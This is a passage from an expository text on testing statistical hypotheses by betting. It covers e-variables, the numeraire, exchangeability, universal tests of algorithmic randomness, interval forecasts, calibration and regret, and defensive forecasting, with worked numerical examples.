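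Suppose the sensor never reports 0. A Skeptic who spends the whole capital on these tickets multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, each round. The capital first exceeds 20 after 29 rounds, reaching 21.2, and first exceeds 20,000 after 94. These numbers also follow from Cournot's principle, because the upper probability of 94 rounds without a 0 is 0.9⁹⁴, or about 1 in 20,000.

This bet loses all of Skeptic's capital if the sensor reports a single 0. A sensor that reports 0 once in a hundred rounds would also violate the hypothesis, but it would probably ruin this Skeptic before long. A more cautious Skeptic spends only half the capital on tickets each round. Any reading other than 0 then multiplies the capital by 19/18, or about 1.056, and a 0 halves it.

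| Rounds | Everything staked, no 0 | Half staked, no 0 | Half staked, one 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 21 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 56 | 370 | 21 | 9.8 |
| 70 | 1,600 | 44 | 21 |
| 94 | 20,000 | 160 | 76 |

The hedge roughly doubles the time needed to reach 20 if no 0 appears, but it lets Skeptic see one 0 and still pass 20 by round 70. The timing of the 0 doesn't matter, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. In the long run, the hedged capital grows if fewer than about 7.2% of readings are 0. If the true share is 9%, the hypothesis is false, but this Skeptic's capital still shrinks toward zero, and only a smaller stake would make it grow.

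### All the bets there are

Staking half the money on tickets against 0 is only one possible bet. *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) describes every e-variable for a hypothesis that requires certain quantities, called constraints, to have an expected value of at most 0. The sensor hypothesis has three constraints: the profits on a ticket against 0, one against 1 and one against 2, each bought for 0.9.

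If the number of constraints is finite, they prove, no e-variable pays more than some payoff of the form

1 + π₁g₁ + π₂g₂ + … + π_d g_d

where the g's are the constraint quantities and the π's are nonnegative numbers. For the sensor, the π's are simply the numbers of tickets that Skeptic buys. Staking everything against 0 means buying 10/9 of a ticket, and staking half means buying 5/9. No payoff on the next reading can improve on the best combinations of these three tickets. With Clerico's theorem, the same is true of whole strategies over many rounds.

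Buying one ticket of each kind wastes money. The three cost 2.70 and always pay exactly 2, because exactly one of them loses. So a sensible Skeptic always leaves out at least one kind. If the sensor seems stuck at 2, Skeptic should buy equal numbers of tickets against 0 and against 1. A pair costs 1.80 and pays 2 if the reading is 2 and 1 otherwise, so it amounts to a 0.80 ticket that pays 1 if the reading is 2. If the sensor keeps reading 2 and Skeptic stakes everything on that ticket each round, the capital grows by a factor of 1.25 a round and passes 20 after 14 rounds.

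### The numeraire

The best choice among these bets depends on what the tester thinks is happening instead. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) consider a tester with a single alternative distribution Q in mind in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*. They prove that there is always an e-variable X\* for which the ratio X/X\* has an expected value of at most 1 under Q, whatever other e-variable X is chosen. They call X\* the numeraire, a finance term for the asset used to measure the value of all others. If Q is right, no other bet is expected to gain on the numeraire. The numeraire also has the largest expected logarithm under Q, so it makes the capital grow fastest over many rounds. The proof needs no assumptions about the set or about Q.

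Suppose the tester believes the sensor reads 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475. We can find the numeraire as follows.

1. Look for the member P\* of the set that is closest to Q. The measure of distance is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected value under Q of log(Q/P). The hypothesis requires the probability of 0 to be at least 0.1, so the closest member raises it to exactly 0.1 and reduces the other two to 0.45 each.
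2. Bet the likelihood ratio Q/P\*. It is 0.5 for a 0 and 0.475/0.45, or 19/18, for the other readings, which is exactly the half-staked bet in the table.
3. Check that this is an e-variable for the whole set. If 0 has probability p, the expected payoff is 0.5p + (19/18)(1 − p). This equals 1 when p is 0.1 and is smaller when p is larger.
4. Compare it with any other e-variable X. Dividing X by Q/P\* and averaging under Q gives the expected value of X under P\*, which is at most 1 because P\* belongs to the set.

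Step 3 would fail for most other members. If the tester had bet against the member with probabilities 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, the payoffs would have been 0.17, 1.36 and 1.36. Under P\*, that bet has an expected value of 1.24, so a tester could get rich even if the hypothesis were true.

Statisticians call P\* the reverse information projection of Q onto the set. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) calls it the sole representative of the hypothesis, because a tester comparing the set with Q can treat P\* as its only member. In the running example, suppose the tester thinks each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.6 and also has a theory about the even-numbered bits. P\* keeps that theory and changes only 0.6 to 0.5. The probabilities of the even-numbered bits cancel in the ratio, which leaves a factor of 1.2 for each odd-numbered bit that is 1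 and 0.8 for each that is 0.

The distance from Q to P\* is also the growth rate of the capital, meaning the expected increase in its logarithm per round. For the sensor with a 5% share of 0s, the rate is 0.0167, so a typical tester needs about 180 rounds to multiply the capital by 20. If the share is 9%, the rate falls to 0.00057 and the tester needs about 5,200 rounds. These figures, like the implied target of a bet, are correct only if Q is correct.

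P\* sometimes lies outside the original set, so Larsson and colleagues look for it in a larger family, the effective null hypothesis. This family contains every measure that no e-variable for the set can provide evidence against, including some with a total probability below 1. Q may also give a positive probability to an event that has probability zero under every member of the set, such as a mismatch in a sequence that is supposed to consist of identical pairs. The numeraire is then infinite if the event happens.

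### Mixtures that no test can exclude

The effective null hypothesis always includes the mixtures of the set's members. A payoff's expected value under a mixture is the average of its expected values under the members, so if none of those is above 1, neither is the average. The same argument applies to the probability that a test rejects, so changing to another kind of test doesn't remove the mixtures from the effective null hypothesis.

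For one toss of the coin whose bias is 1/4 or 3/4, a bet that pays a on heads and b on tails must satisfy a/4 + 3b/4 ≤ 1 and 3a/4 + b/4 ≤ 1. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 2, so the bet's expected value for a fair coin, (a + b)/2, is at most 1. One toss therefore can't provide evidence that the coin is fair rather than biased one way or the other. If one of the two biased coins is picked at random and tossed once, it lands heads with probability 1/2, just as a fair coin does.

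A second toss of the same coin changes this. With either bias, the two tosses differ with probability 3/8, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin. A bet that multiplies the capital by 4/3 if they differ and by 4/5 if they match is fair under both biases, but has an expected value of 16/15 if the coin is fair. Evidence accumulates quickly with more tosses. If 100 tosses give 45 heads and the tester has made one bet against 1/4 and another against 3/4, the smaller of the two is worth about 7,300.

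More tosses help only because the coin keeps its bias. If the hypothesis let the probability switch between 1/4 and 3/4 from one toss to the next, choosing between the two values at random before every toss would produce a sequence indistinguishable from a fair coin's, however long it was. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, make the same distinction with biases of 0.3 and 0.7. Choosing the bias once gives a sequence of about 70% ones or 70% zeros, while choosing it again before each toss gives about half of each.

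Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, show that some test rejects more often under every alternative than under any member of the hypothesis exactly when there is a gap between the mixtures of the hypothesis and the mixtures of the alternatives, once each collection also includes its limits. The size of the gap is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the best tests, the worst-case chances of a false rejection and of a missed one add up to 1 minus this distance, or come as close to that as one likes. In the example, the distance is 0 for one toss and 1/8 for two, so with two tosses the errors add up to at least 7/8. The rule "reject if the tosses differ" achieves this, with error chances of 3/8 and 1/2.

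The statistician Lucien Le Cam found this condition in the 1950s for hypotheses whose distributions all have densities with respect to a common measure. The new theorem drops that requirement, which many ordinary hypotheses violate. In one example, the hypothesis is that every observation equals the same unknown number between 0 and 1, and the alternative is that the observations are independent and uniformly distributed over that interval. No useful test exists with one observation, even though each distribution in the hypothesis is as far as possible from the uniform distribution. With two observations, rejecting the hypothesis if they differ is a perfect test.

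Bets can detect any alternative Q that other tests can detect. Suppose a test rejects with probability at most c under every distribution in the set, and with a higher probability under Q. A ticket that pays 1/c if the test rejects is then an e-variable with an expected value above 1 under Q. Conversely, a tester can turn any e-variable with an expected value above 1 under Q into such a test by capping its payoff and rejecting with a probability proportional to the capped payoff.

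Credal sets already include their mixtures and limits, so this restriction doesn't affect partial hypotheses. For sequences of bits, Larsson and colleagues' results imply that for any single distribution outside a credal set, some test using finitely many bits can distinguish it from the set. But the test may reject only slightly more often under that distribution than under the hypothesis. If bit 1 in the running example has probability 0.501 and everything else obeys the hypothesis, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points for any test, however many bits it uses.

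### Exchangeability and the need for e-processes

Bits are exchangeable if rearranging them doesn't change their probability, so that 0011 is as likely as 0101. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a bias between 0 and 1 at random and then tossed a coin with that bias forever. Testing exchangeability is therefore the same as testing whether the bits come from a coin with some fixed, unknown bias.

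A strictly alternating sequence 010101… is clear evidence against exchangeability, yet no ordinary betting strategy can make money from it. A test supermartingale for a set of distributions must not be expected to grow in any round under any distribution in the set. Under exchangeability, the next bit's probability of being 1 can take any value, however close to 0 or 1, so neither result can raise the capital, as with the even-numbered bits in the running example. Ramdas and colleagues prove that every test supermartingale for exchangeable bits can only stay level or fall, so it has no power against any alternative.

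Betting against each bias separately works. For every bias p, a bettor stakes everything on alternation at the prices that p implies. The evidence against the whole hypothesis is the capital of the least successful bettor. After an even number t of alternating bits, the least successful bettor is the one betting against p = 1/2, whose capital is 2ᵗ, so ten bits are enough to refute the hypothesis at level 1,024. The minimum capital across bettors is an e-process because, at any stopping time, it is no larger than the capital of the bettor against the true bias.

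If the first bit is 0, the minimum is 1, and it rises to 4 if the next bit is 1. Under a bias of 0.99, that rise is almost certain, so after the first bit the minimum is expected to grow nearly fourfold, which the definition of a test supermartingale forbids. But a coin with that bias starts with 0 only 1% of the time, so the expected value after two bits, calculated from the start, is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 4, or about 0.04. An e-process is judged by its expected value from the start, which takes into account that the first bit has already discredited some biases.

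A tester doesn't need to guess strict alternation in advance, because Ramdas and colleagues also construct an e-process for alternatives in which each bit's probability depends on the bit before. They average the likelihood of the data over all such alternatives and divide it by the highest likelihood that any fixed bias gives. Averaging reduces the e-process by a factor roughly proportional to the number of bits, which matters little because the evidence grows exponentially when the dependence is real. The method fails on 00110011…, where a 0 is followed equally often by 0 and by 1, and the e-process tends to zero. A tester can catch this pattern by dividing the stake among alternatives in which each bit depends on the previous one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. No method catches every violation of exchangeability. For example, if the first toss uses a different coin from all the others,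 the sequence isn't exchangeable, but one toss is too little data to show this reliably.

The running example and the sensor hypothesis are fork-convex, but exchangeability is not. A set of distributions is fork-convex if one can follow one member for a while and then switch to another, depending on what has happened so far, without leaving the set. The sensor hypothesis allows this because it constrains each round separately. Exchangeability doesn't allow it, and adding all the distributions that one can reach by switching coins, together with their limits, gives every distribution over sequences of bits. A test supermartingale for exchangeability remains one for all these additions, so it is useless as a test. Koning's axiom, that the evidence against a set is the least evidence against any member, covers both kinds of hypothesis, but a tester can generally expect a single strategy to suffice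 only if the hypothesis is fork-convex.

### When betting prices equal worst-case expectations

Exchangeability also makes the upper probability differ from the betting price, though the two were equal in the running example. The upper probability of starting with 0101 is 1/16, since p²(1 − p)² is largest for a fair coin. But the betting price of a ticket on 0101 is 1, because a bettor limited to bets that are acceptable under every bias can't increase their capital.

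Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, uses a game between Gambler and World to explain when the two numbers agree. Gambler picks a betting strategy and World picks a distribution over the outcomes. World's score is the expected value of some payoff, such as the ticket on 0101, minus Gambler's expected winnings.

- If World has to choose first, it must avoid any distribution that makes an offered bet profitable, or Gambler would exploit that bet without limit. The best score it can secure is then the payoff's largest expected value over the remaining distributions, which is the upper expectation.
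- If Gambler has to choose first, World can reply with the worst possible sequence. Gambler's best strategy limits World's score to the smallest starting capital that guarantees the payoff, which is the betting price.

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the betting price is always at least as high as the upper expectation. The two are equal when the order of play makes no difference, a property called minimax duality.

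Frongillo traces the two calculations to the correspondence between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in 1654. Suppose a player must win two more even matches to collect $100. Fermat's method is to count the possible results. The player collects in one of the four, so the position is worth $25. Pascal's method is to work backwards from the end, which in effect finds a strategy. A gambler with $25 bets it all on the first match and, after a win, bets the $50 on the second, ending with either $100 or nothing.

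Frongillo's draft proves that duality holds for a broad class of games with a finite number of rounds. The 2021 result on global upper expectations had already established duality for most quantities of practical interest, but Frongillo's approach also covers other kinds of bets and shows what duality depends on. Duality extends Ville's work from a single distribution to a set. If an event has upper probability p, then for any factor below 1/p, a single strategy multiplies the capital by at least that factor whenever the event happens. A tester can know that this strategy exists without constructing it.

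The set must consist of exactly those distributions under which none of the offered bets is profitable in any round. It must therefore allow switching between its members partway through, as the sensor hypothesis does. For the sensor, the strategy is also easy to find. The upper probability of 94 rounds without a 0 is 0.9⁹⁴, and a Skeptic who starts with capital 0.9⁹⁴ and stakes all of it against 0 in each round ends with exactly 1 if no 0 appears.

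## Tests that combine all computable tests: randomness and universal prediction

Each bet described so far is designed to detect one kind of failure, such as a sensor that never reports 0 or a coin with a particular bias, and may lose money if the hypothesis is wrong in some other way. A tester can avoid guessing the kind of failure by spreading the stake over every strategy that a computer program can describe. The resulting universal test grew out of attempts to define randomness for infinite sequences.

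### Collectives and Ville's objection

In 1919 von Mises proposed basing probability on collectives, which are infinite sequences of outcomes that satisfy two axioms. In a sequence of 0s and 1s, the share of 1s must converge to a limit, and it must converge to the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. Such a rule includes or skips each bit based only on the bits before it. The sequence 010101… satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because its even-numbered bits are all 1s.

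The second axiom is too strong if it covers every possible rule. For any sequence, some rule selects exactly the positions of the 1s, so no sequence with a limit strictly between 0 and 1 would be a collective. In the 1930s Abraham Wald restricted the axiom to a countable family of rules (one that can be put in a numbered list) and proved that collectives then exist. Bienvenu and Shen (2009) explain his method in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*. It groups the bits by which rules select them and makes each group alternate between 0 and 1. With the single rule "select the bits that follow a 1", it produces 01 followed by 0011 0011 0011 and so on. Half of all the bits are 1s, and so are half of the bits that follow a 1.

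This sequence passes both frequency tests, but its 1s never outnumber its 0s at any point. Ville proved that for every countable family of rules, some sequence satisfies both axioms with a limit of 1/2 even though its 1s never outnumber its 0s. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence.

Skeptic can exploit the pattern by staking everything on 0 whenever the counts are equal, because the next bit must then be 0. In the example, this doubles the capital at bits 1, 3, 7, 11 and so on, and the capital reaches 1,024 at bit 35. Bienvenu and Shen give a strategy that works for all sequences in which the 1s never lead. If the lead of the 0s grows without limit, Skeptic can stake the same small sum on 0 every time and never go broke. Otherwise, the lead eventually stops falling below some value but keeps returning to it. From then on, betting on 0 is safe whenever the lead is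 at that value. Skeptic doesn't know which case applies or what the value is, but can divide the initial capital among all the possibilities.

Frequency tests miss such patterns because a bettor's total winnings can grow without limit while the average per round shrinks to zero. This was not obvious at the time, and the probabilist William Feller, reviewing one of Ville's early papers, saw no reason to replace selection rules with betting strategies.

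### Which strategies may bet

Ville's idea leads to a definition of randomness. A sequence is random for a distribution P if no strategy in a stated class makes unbounded capital by betting on it at P's prices. The class has to be restricted because, for any sequence, some strategy always bets everything on the correct next bit. A countable class is again small enough, because Ville's inequality implies that each strategy has probability zero of making unbounded capital if P is correct, and the union of countably many events of probability zero also has probability zero.

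In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church suggested using the selection rules that a computer could carry out. Applying the same idea to betting strategies gives three common notions of randomness.

| Notion | What a program can do with the strategy's capital | When a sequence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf randomness | Approximate it from below | The capital is unbounded |
| Computable randomness | Compute it to any precision | The capital is unbounded |
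| Schnorr randomness | Compute it to any precision | The capital keeps exceeding some unbounded growth function that a program can compute |

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can list larger and larger lower bounds that converge to it, without necessarily showing how close they are. Martin-Löf randomness uses the lower semicomputable strategies, which form the largest class, so it is the strictest of the three notions. Schnorr randomness is the most lenient.

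Per Martin-Löf's original definition of 1966 requires a random sequence to avoid every set that a program can cover with intervals of arbitrarily small total probability. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that this is equivalent to the betting version, but he objected to the definition. He saw no reason to allow approximations from below and not from above, and he proved that some sequences survive every computable strategy without being Martin-Löf random. His objection is reasonable if the bets are supposed to be real, because someone who knows only a lower bound on their future capital can't work out how much to stake. But Martin-Löf's class of strategies has the great advantage of containing a best one.

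### One strategy that contains all the others

The mixture splits the initial capital among a numbered list of strategies, with 1/2 going to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on. If the tenth strategy multiplies its money by a million, the mixture has at least 1,000,000/1,024, or about 977, times the initial capital. The mixture's capital grows without bound whenever the capital of any strategy in it does.

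Making the list is the difficult part, because no program can always determine whether another program describes a legitimate strategy. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) solves this for tests in general by trimming them. A program that approximates a test from below only raises its bounds, so a checking program can examine each increase and block those that would make the expected payoff too large. Legitimate tests pass unchanged. The others end up with an expected payoff at most twice the allowed limit, and smaller weights correct for that. The method doesn't work for computable strategies, because the checking program can't always determine whether a program will ever produce its next value.

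### Refuting P by predicting better

The mixture's capital has a simple formula. Let K(x) be Skeptic's capital after the bits x. At P's prices the expected capital can't grow, so

K(x)P(x) ≥ K(x0)P(x0) + K(x1)P(x1).

Bets therefore still correspond to likelihood ratios Q/P, with K(x)P(x) in place of Q, except that this distribution may lose some probability at each step. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. So the best strategy against P is the largest semimeasure divided by P.

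This largest semimeasure is Solomonoff's universal mixture M, based on the ideas of the American researcher Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Feed a universal computer random coin flips as its program and let it print bits one at a time. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The leak occurs because some programs stop printing. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, proved that M is at least a constant fraction of every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. Up to a constant factor, the universal test's capital against a computable P is thus

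M(x)/P(x).

M can also be used as a predictor. After a record x, it gives probability M(x1)/M(x) that the next bit is 1. A predictor's probability for the whole record is the product of the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred, so M(x)/P(x) measures how much better M has predicted the record than P has. Refuting P is therefore the same as out-predicting it. If P is correct, the chance that M(x)/P(x) ever reaches c is at most 1/c. M also can't fall far behind P, because it includes P with a fixed positive weight.

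In a letter to Kolmogorov in late 1970, which Bienvenu and Shen publish, Levin stressed that one M works for every P. He proposed rejecting P "with certainty m" if P(x) is less than M(x)/2ᵐ. This generality makes the test only slightly less sensitive. If the best test designed for P detects a deviation of m bits, Levin's detects at least m − 2 log₂ m − c bits, where c is a constant. For a deviation of 100 bits, that is about 87 − c.

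### Capital as bits saved

The same ratio measures compression. A code suited to P uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for x, so halving the probability adds one bit. The code for a fair coin uses 100 bits for 100 tosses. If 70 of the tosses land heads, a code designed for a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads uses 88.1 bits. The saving of 11.9 bits is the base-2 logarithm of about 3,700, the capital that Skeptic earned earlier by betting as if heads had probability 0.7. In general, multiplying the capital by c corresponds to saving log₂ c bits.

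For the universal test, the code consists of all computer programs. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the logarithm of the universal test is the largest number of bits by which a program for some beginning of the sequence is shorter than P's code for that beginning. A sequence is therefore Martin-Löf random for a computable P exactly when no such program is shorter than P's code by more than some fixed number of bits. If a 900-bit program prints the first 1,000 bits of a supposedly fair sequence, the evidence against fairness is about 100 bits, or a factor of 10³⁰, up to the constant.

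The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that each one marks its own end. In Levin's example, a length n is chosen at random from about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and a fair coin is then tossed n times. Every string of n bits has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁰⁾, so P's code needs n + 100 bits. An ordinary program needs only about n bits, because its length reveals n. Every string would then seem to be compressed by 100 bits, and the test would reject this true hypothesis whatever the outcome. A self-delimiting program must also specify n, which removes the apparent compression.

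Bienvenu and colleagues also describe the test as a game between Alice and Bob. Alice chooses an infinite sequence, and Bob names a finite string x without seeing it. If her sequence begins with x, she pays him 1/P(x). This is a bet on one improbable event, as in Cournot's principle, but Bob lets a random program choose the event. If a k-bit program prints a string, Bob names that string with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose a 20-bit program prints a hundred 1s. If Alice's sequence begins that way and P is the fair coin, Bob's average winnings are at least 2⁸⁰. For a jumbled string of the same length whose shortest program has about 100 bits, the same calculation gives about 1. The discussion of lotteries needed a separate rule that the test be simple. Here a tester may name any event, but the longer its shortest description, the less naming it adds to the average winnings.

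### What the tester still has to decide

The universal test doesn't require anyone to guess how a hypothesis might fail, but no program can compute it. A program can approximate M(x) from below, so if the capital has passed 1,000, the program can confirm this with enough time, and the hypothesis is refuted. It can never rule out that the capital has passed 1,000, because it may still find a short program that produces the data. A hypothesis that has survived so far may therefore still be refuted by the same data.

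The capital also depends on the programming language. If translating programs from one language into another takes 20 bits, the capital in the two languages can differ by a factor of about a million, so a thousandfold gain in one may be no gain in the other. The limit on false refutations still holds in any language that the tester fixes beforehand. But a tester who chooses the language after seeing the data can choose one in which those data have a very short program, which brings back the problem of hindsight.

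Only infinite sequences can be strictly classified as random or non-random. Bienvenu and Shen point out that no sharp line separates random from non-random strings of a given length. Replacing the first million bits of a random coin-tossing sequence with 0s leaves it random, because betting on those bits yields only a finite gain, however large. Any real record is finite, so in practice the test yields an amount of capital, and someone has to decide how much is enough to reject the hypothesis.

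### When random for a set means random for a member

Bienvenu and colleagues extend the universal test to sets of distributions, starting with coins of unknown but constant bias. A test for this set is an e-variable that a program can approximate from below. This set again has a universal test, which is at least a constant fraction of every other test.

A sequence that passes this test is random for some particular bias. The proof uses a uniform test, which takes a sequence and a distribution P as inputs and has an expected value of at most 1 under every P. The universal test for the set is the smallest value that the best uniform test gives the sequence under any distribution in the set. Koning's axiom about the evidence against a set is therefore a theorem here. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) adds that the bias is unique, because the share of 1s in a random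 sequence converges to it.

The theorem holds for any effectively compact set. For distributions over sequences of bits, this means that the set is closed and a program can eventually detect any distribution outside it. The running example meets this condition because, if a distribution violates one of the example's equations P(y1) = P(y0), calculating the two probabilities precisely enough will reveal the difference.

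If a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that isn't closed, a sequence can pass every test of the hypothesis without being random for any distribution in the set. One example is the hypothesis that a coin's bias is greater than 1/2. Any test of this hypothesis has an expected value of at most 1 for every bias above 1/2. The expected value can't jump upwards at the limit, so it is also at most 1 for a bias of exactly 1/2. A sequence that is random for a fair coin therefore passes every test, although it isn't random for any bias above 1/2.

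The ratio M(x)/P(x) can miss strong evidence against a set if P is the member that fits the data best. Suppose that in the running example the odd-numbered bits are all 1s and the even-numbered bits come from a fair coin. After 2,000 bits, M(x) is roughly 2 to the power −1,000, because any program for the data must contain the thousand flips. One member of the set gives probability 1 to those flips and 1/2 to each odd-numbered bit, so it also gives the record a probability of 2 to the power −1,000. The ratio is about 1, which suggests no evidence against the set, even though a Skeptic who staked everything on 1 at each odd-numbered bit would have doubled the capital a thousand times.

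The uniform test avoids this mistake because it has access to P's probabilities. If P predicts every even-numbered bit perfectly, a program that can look up those probabilities can copy the even-numbered bits and only has to describe the odd-numbered ones. The comparison then covers only the part for which the hypothesis makes predictions.

However, access to P can let a tester refute P merely because its probabilities encode the observed sequence. For example, given a random coin-tossing sequence, P could make each bit a fair flip, except that it raises the probability of 1 very slightly wherever the sequence has a 1. If the increases shrink fast enough, a tester without access to the exact probabilities cannot refute P with this sequence, but a tester with access can read the whole sequence off the increases and bet on it. The two kinds of test agree for coins of constant bias, and for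 any other effectively compact set of distributions in which no sequence is random for two different members.

There is a distribution for which every sequence passes the uniform test, so no observation could refute it. Such a distribution can't be computable, because for any computable distribution, a program can produce a sequence that fails the test by always choosing a next bit to which the distribution assigns probability at most 2/3.

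### Interval forecasts

A partial hypothesis can also give a range of probabilities for each bit. De Cooman and De Bock develop this version in *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021). Forecaster announces an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1, and Skeptic may sell tickets at the lower end and buy them at the upper end. A sequence is random for the forecasts if no strategy in the chosen class makes Skeptic infinitely rich. In the running example, Forecaster announces 1/2 before each odd-numbered bit and the interval from 0 to 1 before each even-numbered bit.

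De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and imprecision*, prove that this betting definition agrees with tests for sets if the forecasts are computable and never fix a probability at exactly 0 or 1. They also prove that a universal strategy exists, so the running example has a single strategy that becomes infinitely rich whenever any lower-semicomputable strategy does. Coins of unknown constant bias don't fit this framework, because a forecast for each bit can't express that the bias stays the same. For these coins, as for exchangeable bits in general, the universal test works but no betting strategy can win.

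An interval can describe a sequence for which no constant forecast is accurate. Suppose each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.4 and each even-numbered bit with probability 0.6. A constant forecast of 0.5 fails, because Skeptic can bet on 0 at odd positions and on 1 at even ones. A constant interval passes if and only if it contains both 0.4 and 0.6.

Sometimes there is no narrowest interval that passes. Suppose toss number i lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√(i + 1)). A forecast of exactly 1/2 fails, because the squared differences between 1/2 and these probabilities have an infinite sum. But the interval from 1/2 to 0.51 passes, as does any interval from 1/2 to a number above 1/2, because the probabilities eventually enter the interval and stay there.

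In both examples the interval is only a simplification, since precise forecasts that vary from toss to toss would also work. However, De Cooman and De Bock prove that some sequences are random for a constant interval but not for any more precise computable forecasts. They conclude that randomness is inherently imprecise.

De Cooman and colleagues report a later result in the 2023 paper that qualifies this conclusion. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a constant interval if and only if it is random for some system of precise forecasts within that interval, though there may be no computable system of this kind. So a sequence that is random for the set is random for one of its members, as with effectively compact sets generally. The imprecision is then a feature of the hypotheses we can state and need not be a feature of the sequence itself, but the practical effect is the same for a forecaster,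 who can use only computable hypotheses.

### Calibration and regret as winnings

Most real forecasters announce one forecast at a time and never say what they would have forecast if events had gone differently, so their forecasts are compatible with many complete forecasting systems. Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, proves that for practically every event of interest, the betting price based on the announced forecasts equals the highest probability that any forecasting system gives to the event. Rejecting the forecasts thus amounts to rejecting every system that could have produced them.

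In *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, Derr and Williamson (2024) use a similar betting game to connect calibration and regret, two common ways of judging forecasts in machine learning. Calibration requires the average forecast to match the average outcome on a chosen group of rounds. Regret compares the forecaster's total loss, under some scoring rule, with that of an expert who forecast the same outcomes.

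Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.3 probability of rain on each of 200 days, and it rains on 80 of them. A gambler who each day spends 0.3 on a ticket that pays 1 if it rains will spend 60 in total and collect 80. The profit of 20 is the calibration error, 0.4 − 0.3, times the number of days.

Regret is also a betting profit. If an expert forecast 0.4 every day, the squared errors add up to 50 for the forecaster and 48 for the expert, so the regret is 2. A gambler can earn this 2 by collecting the forecaster's squared error each day and paying the expert's. The gambler then gains 0.13 on a rainy day and loses 0.07 on a dry one. At the forecaster's own 0.3 probability of rain, the gambler loses 0.01 a day on average, so the forecaster has no grounds for refusing the bet.

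The regret bet is the same as buying 0.2 tickets at 0.3 and throwing away 0.01, which wastes 0.05 per ticket. If the expert had said 0.31, the gambler would buy 0.02 tickets and throw away 0.0001, wasting only 0.005 per ticket. Regret bets can come as close as we like to calibration bets. Derr and Williamson prove a general version of this for forecasts of properties such as probabilities and averages. Calibration bets are at least as good as any other bet the forecasts allow, regret bets are almost as good, and each criterion can be approximately expressed in terms of the other.

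When no permitted gambler gets rich, we can say either that the forecasts fit the outcomes or that the outcomes are random with respect to the forecasts, since both statements describe the same relation.

Their gambler starts with nothing, may go into debt and adds up the profits, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the total. With a logarithmic scoring rule, however, the sum is the logarithm of a product. If each forecaster's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, the regret of P against an expert Q is log₂ of the capital that Skeptic would have made by betting Q against P. With Solomonoff's M as the expert, the regret is log₂(M(x)/P(x)), the logarithm of the universal test.

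## Forecasting with partial hypotheses that act as gamblers

So far, Forecaster has announced probabilities and Skeptic has looked for bets that beat them. But Forecaster can also choose forecasts so that no bettor in a known class can win anything. If the class includes suitable bettors for every partial hypothesis on a list, the forecasts end up agreeing with all the true ones.

### A forecast that leaves the bettor no gain

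In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer change the order of play. Before each bit, Skeptic announces a rule S(p), the number of tickets he will buy at each possible price p, where a negative number means he sells. Forecaster then picks the price, Reality produces the bit y, and Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p). The rule must be continuous, so the number of tickets can't jump at any price.

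Forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If S(p) is 0 at some price, Forecaster announces that price and Skeptic doesn't bet.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, Forecaster announces 1, so each ticket costs as much as it could ever pay.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, Forecaster announces 0, so Skeptic gets nothing for the tickets he sells.

A continuous function that is never 0 can't change sign, so there are no other cases. For example, if Skeptic will buy 10(0.6 − p) tickets, Forecaster announces p = 0.6. Skeptic's capital never grows, even if Reality tries to help him.

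The proof fails if Skeptic's strategy isn't continuous. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price. In a construction due to Dawid, Reality produces a 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and a 0 otherwise, so Skeptic gains at least 0.5 in every round, whatever Forecaster announces. If Skeptic's strategy is continuous, the number of tickets he buys must reach zero somewhere near 0.5 as he switches from buying to selling, and Forecaster can announce that price. Vovk and colleagues consider continuity a mild restriction, because an observer who measures forecasts with finite precision can't tell 0.5 from a number just below it.

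*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) extends the result from bits to much more general outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to Levin's lemma about tests of randomness. That lemma also underlies the distribution mentioned earlier that no sequence can refute.

### How a hypothesis bets

Kosoy uses this idea to learn from a list of partial hypotheses. Forecaster now announces a distribution over the whole infinite sequence and updates it after every observation. Each hypothesis has gamblers who bet against the forecast whenever it lies too far outside the hypothesis's credal set.

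In the sensor example, if the forecast gives the reading 0 a probability of 0.02 when at least 0.1 is required, a gambler can buy tickets at a price of 0.02 that pay 1 if the reading is 0. Each ticket has an expected profit of at least 0.08, whichever distribution in the set is true.

A bet like this exists for any forecast at a positive distance from a convex set. If we picture distributions as points, a flat surface (a hyperplane) separates the forecast from the set. This surface gives a payoff whose expected value is higher under every distribution in the set than under the forecast, so the gambler buys that payoff at the forecast's price. The result requires convexity. For example, no such bet exists against a forecast of 1/2 for one toss of the earlier coin whose bias is either 1/4 or 3/4.

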